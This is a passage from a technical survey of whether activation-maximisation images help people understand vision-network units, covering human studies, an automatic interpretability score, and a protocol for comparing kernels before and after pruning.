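The two photographs also came from opposite ends of the unit's range, which made the choice as easy as possible. If a unit responds to dogs' ears, a participant who thinks it detects brown fur will still choose correctly between a spaniel and an empty sky. The 82% is therefore closer to an upper bound than to a typical level of understanding.

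*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) found that people can also solve this task by elimination. The study used photographs as examples and replaced the strongly activating ones with photographs from the middle of the unit's ranking, which carry almost no information about what the unit detects. Accuracy should have fallen to 50%, but it was 60.0% for ResNet-50 (62 participants) and 53.6% for the vision transformer ViT-B/32 (46 participants), probably because people rejected whichever test photograph resembled the weakly activating examples.

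This baseline differs between networks, so accounting for it can change which network looks more interpretable. In an earlier study, ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80%, but ViT-B/32 ranks higher when each score is measured from that network's own baseline. The same could happen when comparing a network before and after pruning.

### Covering part of a photograph

Someone who knows which feature drives a unit should be able to predict what happens when part of a photograph is hidden. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested this on units from nine layers of Inception V1:

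1. Take a photograph that activates the unit strongly.
2. Make two copies and cover a square of 90 × 90 pixels in each with a plain colour. In one copy the square goes where it lowers the response most, and in the other where it lowers it least.
3. Show a participant nine example images for the unit, and ask which copy still activates it more.

Chance is again 50%. The study recruited 323 people online, and 50 of them supplied the data for each type of example:

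| Example images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 60 ± 3% |
| Maximising images | 67 ± 4% |
| Photographs, partly blurred photographs, or a mixture of photographs and maximising images | 66–67% |

By the definition above, the benefit of the maximising images was about seven percentage points. Simple rules that ignore the unit did nearly as well as people who saw these images. Always choosing the copy in which the main object is less hidden was correct 63% of the time, as was choosing the copy whose covered area had less contrast. Mixing maximising images with photographs, as many researchers do, was no better than using either alone.

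Two of the researchers did all the trials themselves and scored only one to six points higher than the participants, so carelessness doesn't explain the low scores. The task may explain some of the difficulty, because a square of fixed size can't always cover the important feature neatly. Accuracy tended to rise when the two copies differed more in their effect on the unit. It also varied a lot between units, from one clearly below chance to a few with high scores.

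Newer regularisers may produce images that are easier to understand. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports a similar experiment with 174 participants, in which both the visualisation method and the network affected how often people chose correctly. But the experiment used class units, so it is unclear whether the improvement carries over to hidden kernels.

### Larger and newer networks

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, again used the choice between two photographs, this time to test nine networks. These ranged from GoogLeNet (also called Inception V1), with 6.8 million weights, to a network with 89 million. More than 1,900 people judged 767 units. When the examples were photographs, people chose correctly about 80% of the time for all nine networks, and none was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which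 was by then almost a decade old.

People were less accurate with maximising images than with photographs for every network where the researchers tried both. The researchers left out vision transformers because they didn't trust the available ways of making the images. People did significantly better with maximising images from a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples than with those from the ordinary ResNet-50, though photographs were still much more helpful. This improvement fits the earlier finding that such networks produce less high-frequency noise.

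Poor tuning of the images probably doesn't explain the gap. The usual settings suit GoogLeNet, so the researchers chose the number of steps and the strength of the diversity term separately for each unit. They also made sure the final images activated the unit at least as strongly as any photograph did.

In a slightly harder version of the task, run on two versions of ResNet-50, participants judged photographs around the 99th percentile of the unit's responses instead of the most extreme ones. Responses at that level are still very strong, but accuracy fell sharply when the examples were photographs and fell close to chance when they were maximising images.

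The distribution of responses has a single peak and tapers off smoothly, so it gives no sign that the unit does something different at the very top of its range, which would make the harder test unfair. For these two networks at least, people seem to have learned from the maximising images to recognise the few photographs that activate the unit most strongly, and little else. This is what one would expect if, as Geirhos and colleagues argue, the extremes of a function do not determine most of its behaviour.

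The three experiments share several authors and use closely related tasks, so they are not fully independent. Their agreement is still reasonably good evidence that photographs are at least as helpful as maximising images for predicting responses to photographs.

### Finding planted faults

If a network reacts strangely to something absent from the available photographs, the most activating photographs won't show it, but an optimised image might. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* by planting 12 faults in a ResNet-50. They retrained it on ImageNet with a small share of altered or mislabelled pictures, so that each trigger would produce a particular wrong label. Some triggers were small patches, such as a smiley face that produced the label "bullfrog". Others were styles applied to the whole picture, and the rest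 were ordinary objects, such as a fork that produced the label "cicada".

The researchers showed 1,000 people synthesised images and asked them to pick the trigger from eight options, so random guessing would score 12.5%. Each of the nine synthesis methods had its own group of 100 participants, and another group saw images from all nine. Four of the methods used activation maximisation. Most of the others optimised a patch to fool the network when pasted into a photograph.

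No method helped people find the trigger more than half the time, and none worked for the style triggers. Activation maximisation in Fourier space was unsuccessful, but a version that maximised the wrongly predicted class and generated the image with a small network was among the best methods. The choice of regulariser therefore mattered a lot.

Images for hidden units were less effective than images for the class. For each fault, Casper and colleagues visualised the ten units in the second-to-last layer that most increased the score of the wrong label. They suggest that a trigger usually activates a pattern across several units, and that many of the features in the ten images were unrelated to the trigger. The result is discouraging for anyone hoping to find a network's faults by looking through pictures of its kernels.

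It is hard to tell how far the results apply to real faults. Planted faults tend to be unusually strong associations, which should make them easier to find, and real users don't get a list of eight answers. But the test used only 12 faults in one network, and the researchers say a method that fails it may still have some value.

### Recent studies that ask people to point or describe

Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two photographs with tasks that people can't solve by eliminating the wrong option. They analysed 377 people's responses to features that sparse autoencoders had found in the last layer of six vision transformers. For each feature, participants saw a maximising image made with MACO, along with nine photographs and heat maps of where the feature was active in them. Some participants then clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph.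 Others described the feature in their own words.

On the clicking task, where chance is 50, median scores ranged from 71 for the DINOv2 network to 86 for an ordinary classifier. People can therefore often locate a feature when they have all three kinds of evidence. The experiment doesn't show how much the maximising image contributed, because nobody did the task without it. Networks whose features were active in small, well-defined regions scored higher, but this pattern is tentative because the experiment included only six networks.

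Görgün and colleagues tested their own method, VITAL, on 58 people. When participants described what a class image showed, their descriptions were much closer to the true class for VITAL than for MACO or the Fourier method. For hidden units, participants rated how well each image matched the photograph patches that activate the unit most. VITAL also did better on this task, but it constructs its images to resemble such patches, so the ratings are a weak test of whether people understand the unit.

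Zhou and colleagues ran a smaller test of their diffusion method. Four people and two AI models looked at sets of four images for each of 100 features, without knowing which method had made them. They described what the images had in common and rated how clear it was. The diffusion method scored higher than MACO with every type of rater. But a set of images can have a clear common subject even if the feature responds to something else, so the ratings do not measure how accurately the images represent the feature.

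### A similarity score in place of the participant

Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units with people would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) therefore introduced the Machine Interpretability Score (MIS), which uses a measure of how alike two images look to solve the same two-photograph task.

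Let $E^+$ be the example images that activate the unit strongly and $E^-$ those that activate it weakly. Let $q^+$ and $q^-$ be the test photographs with the high and the low response. The similarity measure $f$ compares two images, and its average over a set of $K$ examples is

$$s(q,E)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{e\in E} f(q,e).$$

For each photograph, the method calculates how much closer it is to the strong examples than to the weak ones:

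$$\Delta(q)=s(q,E^+)-s(q,E^-).$$

The estimated probability of a correct choice is then

$$p=\sigma\big(\alpha\,[\Delta(q^+)-\Delta(q^-)]\big),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

The MIS is the average of $p$ over 20 tasks with different images. The constant $\alpha$ sets how steeply confidence rises with the difference in similarity, and the researchers fitted it to human results for 5% of the units. They used DreamSim for $f$, a measure fine-tuned on people's judgements of which images look alike.

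For example, suppose $q^+$ has a similarity of 0.5 to the strong examples and 0.3 to the weak ones, while $q^-$ has 0.35 and 0.4. The differences are 0.2 and −0.05. With $\alpha=10$, chosen for illustration, $p=\sigma(2.5)\approx 0.92$.

Suppose the strong examples are uninformative, with a similarity of 0.35 to both photographs. The weak examples alone still give differences of 0.05 and −0.05, so $p=\sigma(1)\approx 0.73$. Weak examples can therefore raise the score by elimination, which also helps people.

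The MIS is well validated when the examples are photographs. Across the networks that people had already judged, average MIS and average human accuracy had a correlation of 0.98. For single units the correlation was 0.80, close to the 0.82 that the researchers estimated as the highest possible given the noise in the human results.

They also used the score to predict human accuracy on new units. They picked untested units with the highest and lowest scores from GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 and gave them to 236 new participants. The high-scoring units had an average MIS of 0.99 and the low-scoring ones about 0.6, and human accuracy was close to these values.

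The evidence is weaker for maximising images. The MIS again correlated strongly with human accuracy (0.95), but this comparison used averages for whole networks, so it doesn't show that the MIS can be used to identify which kernels within a network have more understandable maximising images.

Checking against people is important because some automatic measures fail the check. *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning With and Without Humans* (2021) reports that measures computed without people did not reflect what made explanations useful to people. In the planted-fault experiment, CLIP was worse than human participants at recognising the triggers. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) proposes other automatic measures, including one for how clearly a unit's examples share a theme, and compares them with human judgements.

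Zimmermann and colleagues used the MIS to score more than 70 million units in 835 networks. The average score per network ranged from 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet had the highest. More accurate classifiers tended to have lower scores. Researchers can apply the MIS to pruned networks in the same way.

A high score predicts only that people could match the photographs that activate a unit most strongly to the unit's example images. It doesn't identify the feature they would use or show that the rest of the network relies on the unit. A ResNet-50 with random starting weights scored above chance, apparently because its units responded mostly to colour. The standard score also covers only extreme responses, where the task is easiest, although researchers can calculate it for weaker ones.

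The published averages leave out units whose response never changes, so a network with many dead units could still have a high average. Zimmermann and colleagues also warn that people might design networks for a high MIS and end up with ones that score well but are still hard to understand.

### What the viewer adds

People can see things in a maximising image that the kernel doesn't respond to. Pareidolia is the tendency to see familiar things, especially faces, in patterns that don't contain them, such as clouds. Maximising images seem likely to provoke it because they often repeat curves, spots and fur-like textures without a clear layout. For example, two dark spots above a curve can look like an animal's face even if the kernel responds only to the spots.

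None of these experiments tested for pareidolia directly, but some of their results suggest that a feeling of recognition is an unreliable sign of understanding. In the 2023 study of nine networks, participants who had seen photographs were more often right when they were more confident, but for maximising images this was true of at most two networks. Colin and colleagues found that people were most confident about features from DINOv2, although that network came last on the clicking task and people's descriptions of its features agreed the least. People also confidently described some features in ways that didn't fit the photographs.

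Agreement between viewers doesn't rule out pareidolia, since many people can see the same face in a cloud. A better control is to show viewers the maximising image of a different kernel from the same layer. If they find it just as easy to name and just as good a match for photographs that strongly activate the first kernel, they are probably reading the name into the image.

Labels and example photographs can also influence what people see in an image. A vague brown texture looks much more like a dog once someone has read the label "terrier" or seen the terriers that activate the unit. Görgün and colleagues acknowledge this about one part of their study, in which participants rated how well an image matched a given word. Researchers can avoid the problem by writing down a name for the pattern before they see any labels or photographs, then testing whether that name predicts the unit's responses.

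The choice of kernels to show can mislead readers even if every picture is accurate. Suppose a layer has 512 kernels and only 5% of them give a clear picture. Those 26 or so pictures are enough to fill a figure and make the whole layer look intelligible.

Borowski and colleagues compared units chosen for their clear images with randomly chosen ones. Participants were slightly more accurate on the units with clear images, but the difference was not statistically significant. This is weak evidence that selection matters little, because an experiment with ten participants could easily miss a moderate difference. The occlusion study found large differences between units, so a few selected examples can still misrepresent the rest. Showing a random sample of kernels, or every kernel in a layer, would avoid this problem.

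### Images as a source of hypotheses

Defenders of maximising images can reply that an image only needs to suggest a hypothesis about what a kernel does, which researchers then test with photographs, drawn shapes and the weights. The work on curve detectors is a good example of this approach. Borowski and colleagues describe a similar position, which they associate with Olah and colleagues, in which researchers study a network as natural scientists would and hold their claims until something refutes them.

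The defence makes the low accuracies less of a problem, because a source of hypotheses can often be wrong and still be useful if the tests take little effort and researchers run them. Participants in the occlusion study typically spent four to nine seconds on a trial, whereas a researcher may study one kernel for weeks. Prior experience with networks made no difference in the quick task, but it might in slow, careful work.

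For guessing what a kernel detects in photographs, the most activating photographs led to better predictions than maximising images did in the two-photograph task, and they take far less computation to produce. Adding maximising images to the photographs didn't help in the occlusion study. The confidence results are also a problem, because people who feel sure of a hypothesis may not test it.

The defence is more convincing where photographs fall short, such as when a feature is missing from the available data or always appears with something else. The planted faults are the closest test of this. The best optimised images gave people useful leads in that test, but the images of hidden units, which are the ones that matter for studying kernels, were less effective.

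A direct test would take a random sample of kernels and ask some researchers to form hypotheses from maximising images and others from photographs. It would then count how many of each group's hypotheses passed the same tests. The experiments so far measured only quick predictions, ratings and descriptions. Borowski and colleagues also caution that their results don't show how helpful the images are for comparing different networks.

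## What makes a comparison between a pruned and an unpruned network fair

A regulariser may suit one network better than another, and Nguyen and colleagues write in their 2019 survey that different architectures often need different optimisation settings to produce good images. Settings are less of a problem for a pruned network, which usually keeps its architecture. The more basic difficulty with pruning is deciding which kernel of the pruned network to compare with a given kernel of the dense one.

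### Matching the kernels

If researchers delete single weights or slices without retraining, a pruned kernel is the original kernel with some of its weights set to zero. Its response can change because of those zeros, but also because pruning has altered the channels it receives. Researchers can separate the two effects by putting the pruned kernel into the otherwise dense network. If pruning removes whole kernels, the software may renumber the remaining ones, so researchers need a record of the old numbers to match kernels between the networks.

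After fine-tuning or rewinding, a unit's number is only a reasonable guide to which unit it matches in the unpruned network. In *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, Frankle and Bau (2019) tracked units by number in pruned and rewound ResNet-50 networks. They used network dissection, which gives a unit a label such as "grass" if the image regions where it is most active overlap enough with regions that people have marked as grass. After they removed 89% of the weights, nearly 80% of the units that had a label in the unpruned network still had one, and about 70% of those had the same label, so a little over half of the labelled units (0.8 × 0.7 = 56%) kept their label.

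That figure may understate how well matching units by number works. A unit gets a label when the overlap exceeds a fixed threshold, so a slight change in its responses can remove or replace the label. Frankle and Bau also don't report a comparable figure for a dense network retrained from the same early point, so it is unclear how many labels would have changed without pruning.

Blending tests give some further support. In *Sparse Training from Random Initialization*, Adnan, Jain and colleagues (2025) blended the weights of dense networks with those of pruned networks that had started from the same values. Once they had corrected the scale of the blended networks' responses, the error stayed low whatever the proportions of the blend, even at 90% sparsity. Blending averages kernel 17 of one network with kernel 17 of the other, so shuffling the kernels in one network usually ruins the blend,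 even when a matching change in the next layer keeps that network's outputs the same. The low error is therefore evidence that most kernels kept their places, although a few mismatched kernels might not raise it much.

If the pruned network started from new random weights, the numbers mean nothing and researchers have to find the matches. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, did this for four dense networks similar to AlexNet, which had different random starts and nearly equal accuracy. They ran the ImageNet validation photographs through two networks and correlated every channel of a layer in one with every channel of the same layer in the other:

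$$c_{ij} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(A_i-\mu_i)(B_j-\nu_j)\big]}{\sigma_i\,\tau_j}$$

Here $A_i$ and $B_j$ are the responses of kernel $i$ in the first network and kernel $j$ in the second, $\mu_i$ and $\nu_j$ are their means, $\sigma_i$ and $\tau_j$ are their standard deviations, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over photographs and positions. The correlation doesn't depend on the scale of the responses, which is useful because pruning often changes that scale.

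There are two ways to turn these correlations into pairs. One matches each dense kernel with the pruned kernel it correlates with most, and the other uses the one-to-one assignment with the highest total correlation. Suppose dense kernel A correlates at 0.9 with pruned kernel 1 and at 0.8 with pruned kernel 2, while dense kernel B correlates at 0.85 with kernel 1 and at 0.3 with kernel 2. The first method matches both A and B with kernel 1. The second matches A with 2 and B with 1, for a total of 1.65, although A correlates more strongly with 1. Allowing shared matches makes more sense when the pruned network has fewer kernels, since one of them may now perform the function of two dense kernels.

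Even when several kernels could be matched to the same partner, the best correlations in Li and colleagues' networks ranged from about 0.3 to nearly 1. On average, kernels matched best in the first layer and worst in the fourth. Some kernels have no close counterpart in a separately trained network, so a picture of the "matching" kernel would show something else. Researchers should report the correlation with every pair of pictures and leave weak pairs out of the comparison.

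The same calculation can test whether kernels with the same number still correspond after fine-tuning or rewinding. For each kernel in the unpruned layer, researchers find the most correlated kernel in the pruned layer and count how often the two have the same number. In a layer of 512 kernels, chance would produce about one such match.

### What similar layers and masks say about kernels

Ansuini, Medvet and colleagues compared whole layers in *On the Similarity between Hidden Layers* (2020). They trained small VGG-style networks on CIFAR-10 and easier subsets of it, then pruned them with 20 rounds of iterative magnitude pruning and rewinding. They measured similarity with canonical correlation analysis, which finds weighted mixtures of one layer's channels that correlate as strongly as possible with mixtures of the other's, and averages the correlations.

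On the three harder problems, the pruned and dense networks were most alike in the first convolutional layer and the fully connected layer, and least alike around the middle. On the two easier problems, similarity fell steadily with depth. Comparing pictures from middle layers is therefore more likely to pair dissimilar kernels.

On the harder problems, even light pruning lowered the similarity in each layer, but similarity also varied much less between pruning rounds than on the easier problems. This suggests that retraining caused much of the difference, not the number of missing weights. Ansuini and colleagues repeated the pruning 20 times from the same dense network, but they don't report results for a dense network retrained without pruning, which would have shown whether retraining was responsible.

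Two layers can score as highly similar even when their individual kernels don't match. Suppose the dense layer has one kernel for horizontal edges and one for vertical edges, while the pruned layer has two kernels that each respond to a different mixture of the two. Canonical correlation can undo the mixing and give a perfect score, although the kernels' maximising images would look different.

Another approach compares the masks, which record the weights that survived pruning. The usual measure is the Jaccard index, the number of weights that both masks keep divided by the number that at least one keeps. Two random masks that each keep 10% of the weights have an index of about 0.01/0.19 ≈ 0.05, so a measured index should be compared with that of random masks at the same sparsity.

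In *On Iterative Neural Network Pruning, Reinitialization, and the Similarity of Masks*, Paganini and Forde (2020) pruned LeNet in several ways from identical starting weights. Some of the resulting networks were about equally accurate although their masks had little or no overlap. Rewinding and fine-tuning also gave clearly different masks, and the difference grew with each round. With rewinding, but not with fine-tuning, pruning single weights tended to remove everything attached to certain input channels, as if it had removed whole slices.

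Pruning masks with little overlap show that a dense network has many possible pruned versions, though kernels with different weights may still detect similar things. A picture of a pruned kernel comes from only one of these versions, so researchers need several pruning runs and more than one pruning method to describe the effect of pruning in general.

### The first-layer kernel after pruning

The Sobel kernel $w$ shows what pruning alone does to a picture. Magnitude pruning removes its four weights of size 1 first:

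$$w = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & -1\\ 2 & 0 & -2\\ 1 & 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}\quad\longrightarrow\quad w' = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0\\ 2 & 0 & -2\\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

As before pruning, the patch with a norm of at most 1 that produces the highest response points in the direction of the weights, and that response equals the norm of the weights. Pruning reduces the highest response from $\sqrt{12} \approx 3.46$ to $\sqrt{8} \approx 2.83$.

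The cosine of the angle between the two best patches, $w/\|w\|$ and $w'/\|w'\|$, measures how similar they are. Each weight in $w'$ is either equal to the weight in $w$ or zero, so the product $w \cdot w'$ is the sum of the surviving squared weights, which is $\|w'\|^2$. Therefore

$$\cos\theta = \frac{w\cdot w'}{\|w\|\,\|w'\|} = \frac{\|w'\|^2}{\|w\|\,\|w'\|} = \frac{\|w'\|}{\|w\|} = \sqrt{\tfrac{8}{12}} \approx 0.82.$$

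The cosine is the square root of the share of squared weight that survives pruning. Magnitude pruning keeps this share as high as possible for a given number of deletions. Removing the two weights of size 2 instead would delete half as many weights but give a cosine of only 0.58.

In a large kernel with normally distributed weights, removing the half with the smallest magnitudes would leave 93% of the sum of squared weights and a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the original kernel. Removing the smallest 90% would leave 44% and a cosine similarity of 0.66. Moderate pruning should therefore hardly change the activation maximisation image of a first-layer kernel, if the network isn't retrained.

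If each pixel may instead take any value from −1 to 1, the same pruning lowers the maximum response from 8 to 4, a 50% drop, compared with 18% under the other bound.

The gradient of the pruned kernel's response is $w'$, which is zero at seven of the nine pixels, while the dense kernel's gradient is zero at three. Under clipping, pixels with zero gradient keep their starting noise, so the pruned kernel's picture looks noisier, but the extra noise comes from the starting image.

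L2 decay has the opposite effect. It multiplies each pixel by $1-\lambda$ at every step, so a pixel without a gradient keeps $(1-\lambda)^n$ of its starting value after $n$ steps. With $\lambda = 0.01$, less than 1% of the noise is left after 500 steps, and the pruned kernel's picture becomes two clean pixels on grey. With $\lambda = 0.0001$, about 90% of the noise is left even after 1,000 steps. The same pruned kernel can therefore look noisier or cleaner than its dense original depending on $\lambda$, which is unrelated to pruning.

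Blurring can hide the pruning completely. Running the blur described earlier, with weights of ¼, ½ and ¼, down the columns of the pruned patch changes the left column from 0, 2, 0 to ½, 1, ½, and the right column in the same way with the signs reversed. The result is the dense kernel's patch at half strength, so the two pictures are identical after rescaling for display, even though pruning removed four of the six non-zero weights.

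When the target is the mean of a whole channel, each pixel away from the border lies under every kernel weight in turn, so fewer pixels go without a gradient. But if pruning removes all of a first-layer kernel's weights for blue, the image's blue values get no gradient and keep their initial noise. A viewer may then see coloured speckle that the kernel doesn't respond to.

### Kernels that return the starting image

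At high sparsity, a kernel can lose its gradient at every pixel. This happens if pruning has removed all of its weights or broken every path from the image to those that remain. Vysogorets and Kempe (2021), in *Connectivity Matters*, count these disconnected weights as removed too and call the resulting measure effective sparsity. In their small illustration, deleting 11 of 21 connections disconnects another five, leaving only five that have any effect.

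They expect the difference to be negligible in many moderately pruned networks, but it depends on the pruning method. When 99% of a small fully connected network was pruned at random, only about a tenth of the surviving weights still had an effect. Hamblin and colleagues met the same problem when they pruned AlexNet down to the parts that drive one chosen feature. The feature had lost every path to the input in 5.7% of cases with 1% of the network left, and in 80.7% of cases with 0.1% left.

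The search then returns the starting image, which a viewer might take as a sign that the kernel responds most strongly to fine texture. The recorded response may not reveal the failure, because pruning normally leaves biases in place and a cut-off kernel can still output a constant well above zero.

A working kernel can give the same blank result as a dead one if the starting picture does not activate it. To tell the two apart, researchers can run photographs through the network and record the kernel's output before the ReLU. If the output never varies, the kernel is dead, and they should count it and show no picture. If it does vary, they should restart the search from different noise or from a photograph.

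Some kernels still have a path from the input image but none to the network's output. Their maximising images may look good, but these kernels no longer affect the classification.

### Changes in the scale of responses

Most pruned kernels still respond, but more weakly. Saikumar and Varghese (2025), in *Signal Collapse in One-Shot Pruning*, estimate the effect by assuming that a kernel's inputs $h_i$ are independent. The variance of its response over photographs is then the sum over the surviving weights:

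$$\mathrm{Var}(x') = \sum_{i\ \text{kept}} w_i^2\,\mathrm{Var}(h_i)$$

For the Sobel kernel, this predicts that pruning leaves 8/12, or 67%, of the variance. But neighbouring pixels in photographs are far from independent. If all three rows of a patch are the same, the dense kernel's response is four times the difference between left and right and the pruned kernel's is twice that difference, so pruning leaves only 25% of the variance.

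Small losses also compound through the layers. If each of 25 layers keeps 90% of the variance, the last layer has about 7% of the variance it had before pruning.

Batch normalisation makes this worse. It is a step after the convolution in many networks that puts each channel on a standard scale:

$$z = \gamma\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\varepsilon}}+\beta$$

The mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ are stored during training, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant. After pruning, the stored values still describe the unpruned network. Saikumar and Varghese removed 80% of the weights of a large classifier, ResNeXt-101, and its ImageNet accuracy fell below 4.1%. They raised accuracy to 78.9% by restoring the lost variance, without changing any trainable weights.

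The remedy is to measure the stored values again on photographs before making any images. This matters most for deeper kernels, because wrong values in early layers switch the wrong ReLUs on and off. Zhan, Chen and Hu (2026) report in *Adaptive Signal Resuscitation* that, for a ResNet-18 with 70% of its weights removed, this step alone raised CIFAR-10 accuracy from 37.7% to 88.5%, compared with 92.8% for the dense network.

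Weaker responses also give any penalty on the picture more weight in the search. A simple correction is to divide each kernel's response by its standard deviation over photographs before subtracting the penalty.

The correction fails for kernels that have almost stopped responding. Zhan and colleagues found channels that barely responded alongside normal ones in the same layer. They multiplied each kernel by $\sqrt{v_d/v_p}$, where $v_d$ and $v_p$ are the variances of its responses in the dense and pruned networks. A kernel with a ten-thousandth of its old variance would get a factor of 100, which mostly amplifies noise. In a ResNet-50 at 90% sparsity, these factors gave an accuracy of 29.3%, about the same as new stored values alone. Keeping the factor close to 1 for weak channels and correcting the biases gave 55.6%. Comparisons should therefore report $v_p/v_d$ beside each pair of pictures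 and treat kernels that barely respond as a separate group.

### Settings, seeds and viewers

Once the responses are on a common scale, both networks should get the same regulariser, step size and number of steps. Identical settings may still be unfair, because researchers usually tune them on an unpruned network. A second run with settings tuned separately for each network is a useful check. If a difference appears in only one of the two runs, it probably comes from the settings.

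Activation maximisation can produce different images for the same kernel from different random starts, so a single start per kernel can't show whether pruning caused a difference. Researchers can make, say, ten images per kernel in each network from the same ten noise images. For each kernel, they can then compare the average similarity between the two networks' images with the average similarity among images from one network. Pruning has a visible effect only if the similarity between networks is clearly lower. The measure should reflect how alike the images look, not pixel differences, since the same motif may appear in another place.

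The choice of examples and the viewer's expectations can also produce a difference. *Convolutional Neural Networks Do Work with Pre-Defined Filters* (2024) compares the maximising images of a few classes, such as "saxophone", in two dense networks, a ResNet-18 and a variant whose filters are partly fixed in advance. It concludes that the variant's images "look more convincing" and reports that a search through many other images found no ResNet-18 example as good. Readers can't check this conclusion, though it may well be right, because the judges knew which network was which and compared the images by eye.

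A program should pick the pruned and unpruned kernels at random before anyone sees their images. Viewers should then judge the images unlabelled and in random order. Some pairs should come from two runs of activation maximisation on the same unpruned network, to show how often viewers report a difference that pruning can't have caused.

### Accuracy and extra training

If the pruned network is less accurate than the unpruned one, its activation maximisation images may look worse because it is a worse classifier. Researchers can avoid this by pruning less or by retraining the pruned network until the accuracies match, but retraining changes the weights, so each kernel corresponds less closely to its counterpart in the unpruned network.

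Retraining only a few parameters may avoid this dilemma. Zimmer, Andoni and colleagues (2023), in *PERP*, view pruning as a disturbance of features that the network largely retains. They recovered the accuracy of a pruned ResNet-50 on ImageNet by retraining less than 0.5% of its parameters. In language models, retraining only the biases or the normalisation parameters was often enough. If that is also enough for a given image classifier, researchers can match the accuracies of the pruned and unpruned networks without changing the surviving kernel weights.

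With ordinary retraining, the pruned network has had more training than the dense one, and the extra training could itself change the pictures. Researchers can account for this with a dense control that gets the same retraining without pruning, as Zhang (2026) did in *Sparse but Not Simpler*. For rewinding, they should reset the control to the same early point and train it again on the same schedule. Differences between the control and the original dense network then show the effect of retraining alone.

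### Exchanging the images

Two pictures can look different and still excite both kernels equally, or look alike and not do so. A direct test is to show each network the other's maximising image. Let $x_d$ and $x_p$ be the images for the dense and pruned kernels, $a_d$ and $a_p$ their responses, and $m_d$ and $m_p$ their average responses to photographs. The test gives two ratios:

$$r_{d\to p} = \frac{a_p(x_d)-m_p}{a_p(x_p)-m_p},\qquad r_{p\to d} = \frac{a_d(x_p)-m_d}{a_d(x_d)-m_d}$$

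Each ratio is a kernel's response to the other network's image divided by its response to its own image, so the scale of the responses cancels out.

For the Sobel kernel with a limit on the patch's norm, and with $m_d$ and $m_p$ at zero, the pruned kernel's response to the dense patch is 2.31, out of a maximum of 2.83. The dense kernel's response to the pruned patch is 2.83, out of a maximum of 3.46. Both ratios are 0.82, the cosine from the derivation above. The exchange test can replace the cosine for a deeper kernel, where we learn little about the picture by comparing weights.

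With pixels between −1 and 1, the two ratios differ. The dense patch has the right value at every pixel the pruned kernel uses, so $r_{d\to p}$ is 1. The pruned patch has the right values only in the middle row, and the noise left in the other rows averages out, so $r_{p\to d}$ is about 0.5. In this case, pruning has reduced the number of pixels that must have the right values for the kernel to reach its maximum activation.

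| $r_{d\to p}$ | $r_{p\to d}$ | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Near 1 | Near 1 | The kernels share a preferred pattern, and visible differences come mostly from the search |
| Near 1 | Low | The pruned kernel needs only part of the dense kernel's pattern |
| Low | Near 1 | The pruned kernel has lost one of several patterns that excite the dense kernel |
| Low | Low | The kernels prefer different patterns, the match is wrong, or the images contain noise that works on only one network |

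A ratio clearly above 1 means the search on that network stopped at a poor local optimum, since the other network's image produces a higher activation there. Researchers can then repeat the search starting from that image.

The ratios need two baselines. Exchanging images between the dense network and its retrained control shows what ratio to expect without pruning, and using images optimised for other kernels in the same layer shows what ratio unrelated patterns produce. Because the ratios cover only the strongest responses, researchers should also correlate the two kernels' responses to ordinary photographs, even when both ratios are near 1.

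### A protocol

A comparison along these lines could run as follows:

1. Train a dense network, prune it several times with different random seeds, and give a dense control the same retraining.
2. Measure the stored normalisation values again in every pruned network, and compare only networks of about equal accuracy.
3. Draw a random sample of kernels from each layer and fix all the settings before making any images.
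4. Match the kernels by number or by correlation, and report the correlation for each pair.
5. Count the dead kernels and the kernels without a counterpart, and leave them out of the picture comparison.
6. Make images from the same set of noise starts in every network, with at least two regularisers that work in different ways.
7. Exchange the images, and report both ratios beside those for the control and for unrelated kernels.
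8. Have viewers who don't know the source of the images judge whether they differ.
9. Attribute a difference to pruning only if it is larger than the difference between the dense network and its control, and appears with every regulariser and in most of the pruning runs.

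## Which kernels pruning removes, and what they look like

When pruning removes whole kernels, some of the dense network's pictures have no counterpart in the pruned network. The removed kernels may have been duplicates, in which case the remaining pictures would show the same range of patterns with fewer repeats. Whether this happens seems to depend on how the pruning method ranks the kernels.

### Ranking kernels by lost accuracy

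Abbasi-Asl and Yu (2021), in *Structural Compression of Convolutional Neural Networks with Applications in Interpretability*, wanted to make networks easier to interpret by leaving fewer kernels to examine. Their importance index for kernel $i$ in layer $L$ is the accuracy that the network loses without that kernel:

$$\mathrm{CAR}(i,L)=\mathrm{Acc}(N)-\mathrm{Acc}(N_{-i,L})$$

CAR stands for classification accuracy reduction, $N$ is the network, and $N_{-i,L}$ is the same network without the kernel and its connections to the next layer. The index can be negative, since removing a kernel sometimes raises accuracy. The pruning algorithm works on one layer at a time:

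1. Calculate the index of every kernel still in the layer.
2. Remove the kernel with the lowest index.
3. Optionally, retrain the network for a short time.
4. Repeat until accuracy falls to a chosen level.

The algorithm is greedy, meaning it takes the best single step each time without looking ahead. It is also slow, taking about 45 minutes for each removal from AlexNet's first layer and 72 hours to go through all 96 kernels.

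The greedy algorithm can handle duplicate kernels because it recalculates the index after each deletion. Suppose a network with 57% accuracy has two identical edge detectors, A and B, and one green detector, C. Removing A or B alone lowers accuracy by 0.2 points, because the next layer still gets the same pattern from the other. Removing C lowers it by 1 point, and removing both A and B lowers it by 7. A method that ranks the kernels once and deletes the lowest two would delete A and B. The greedy algorithm deletes A and recalculates, which raises B's index to 6.8, so it deletes C next and the network keeps an edge detector.

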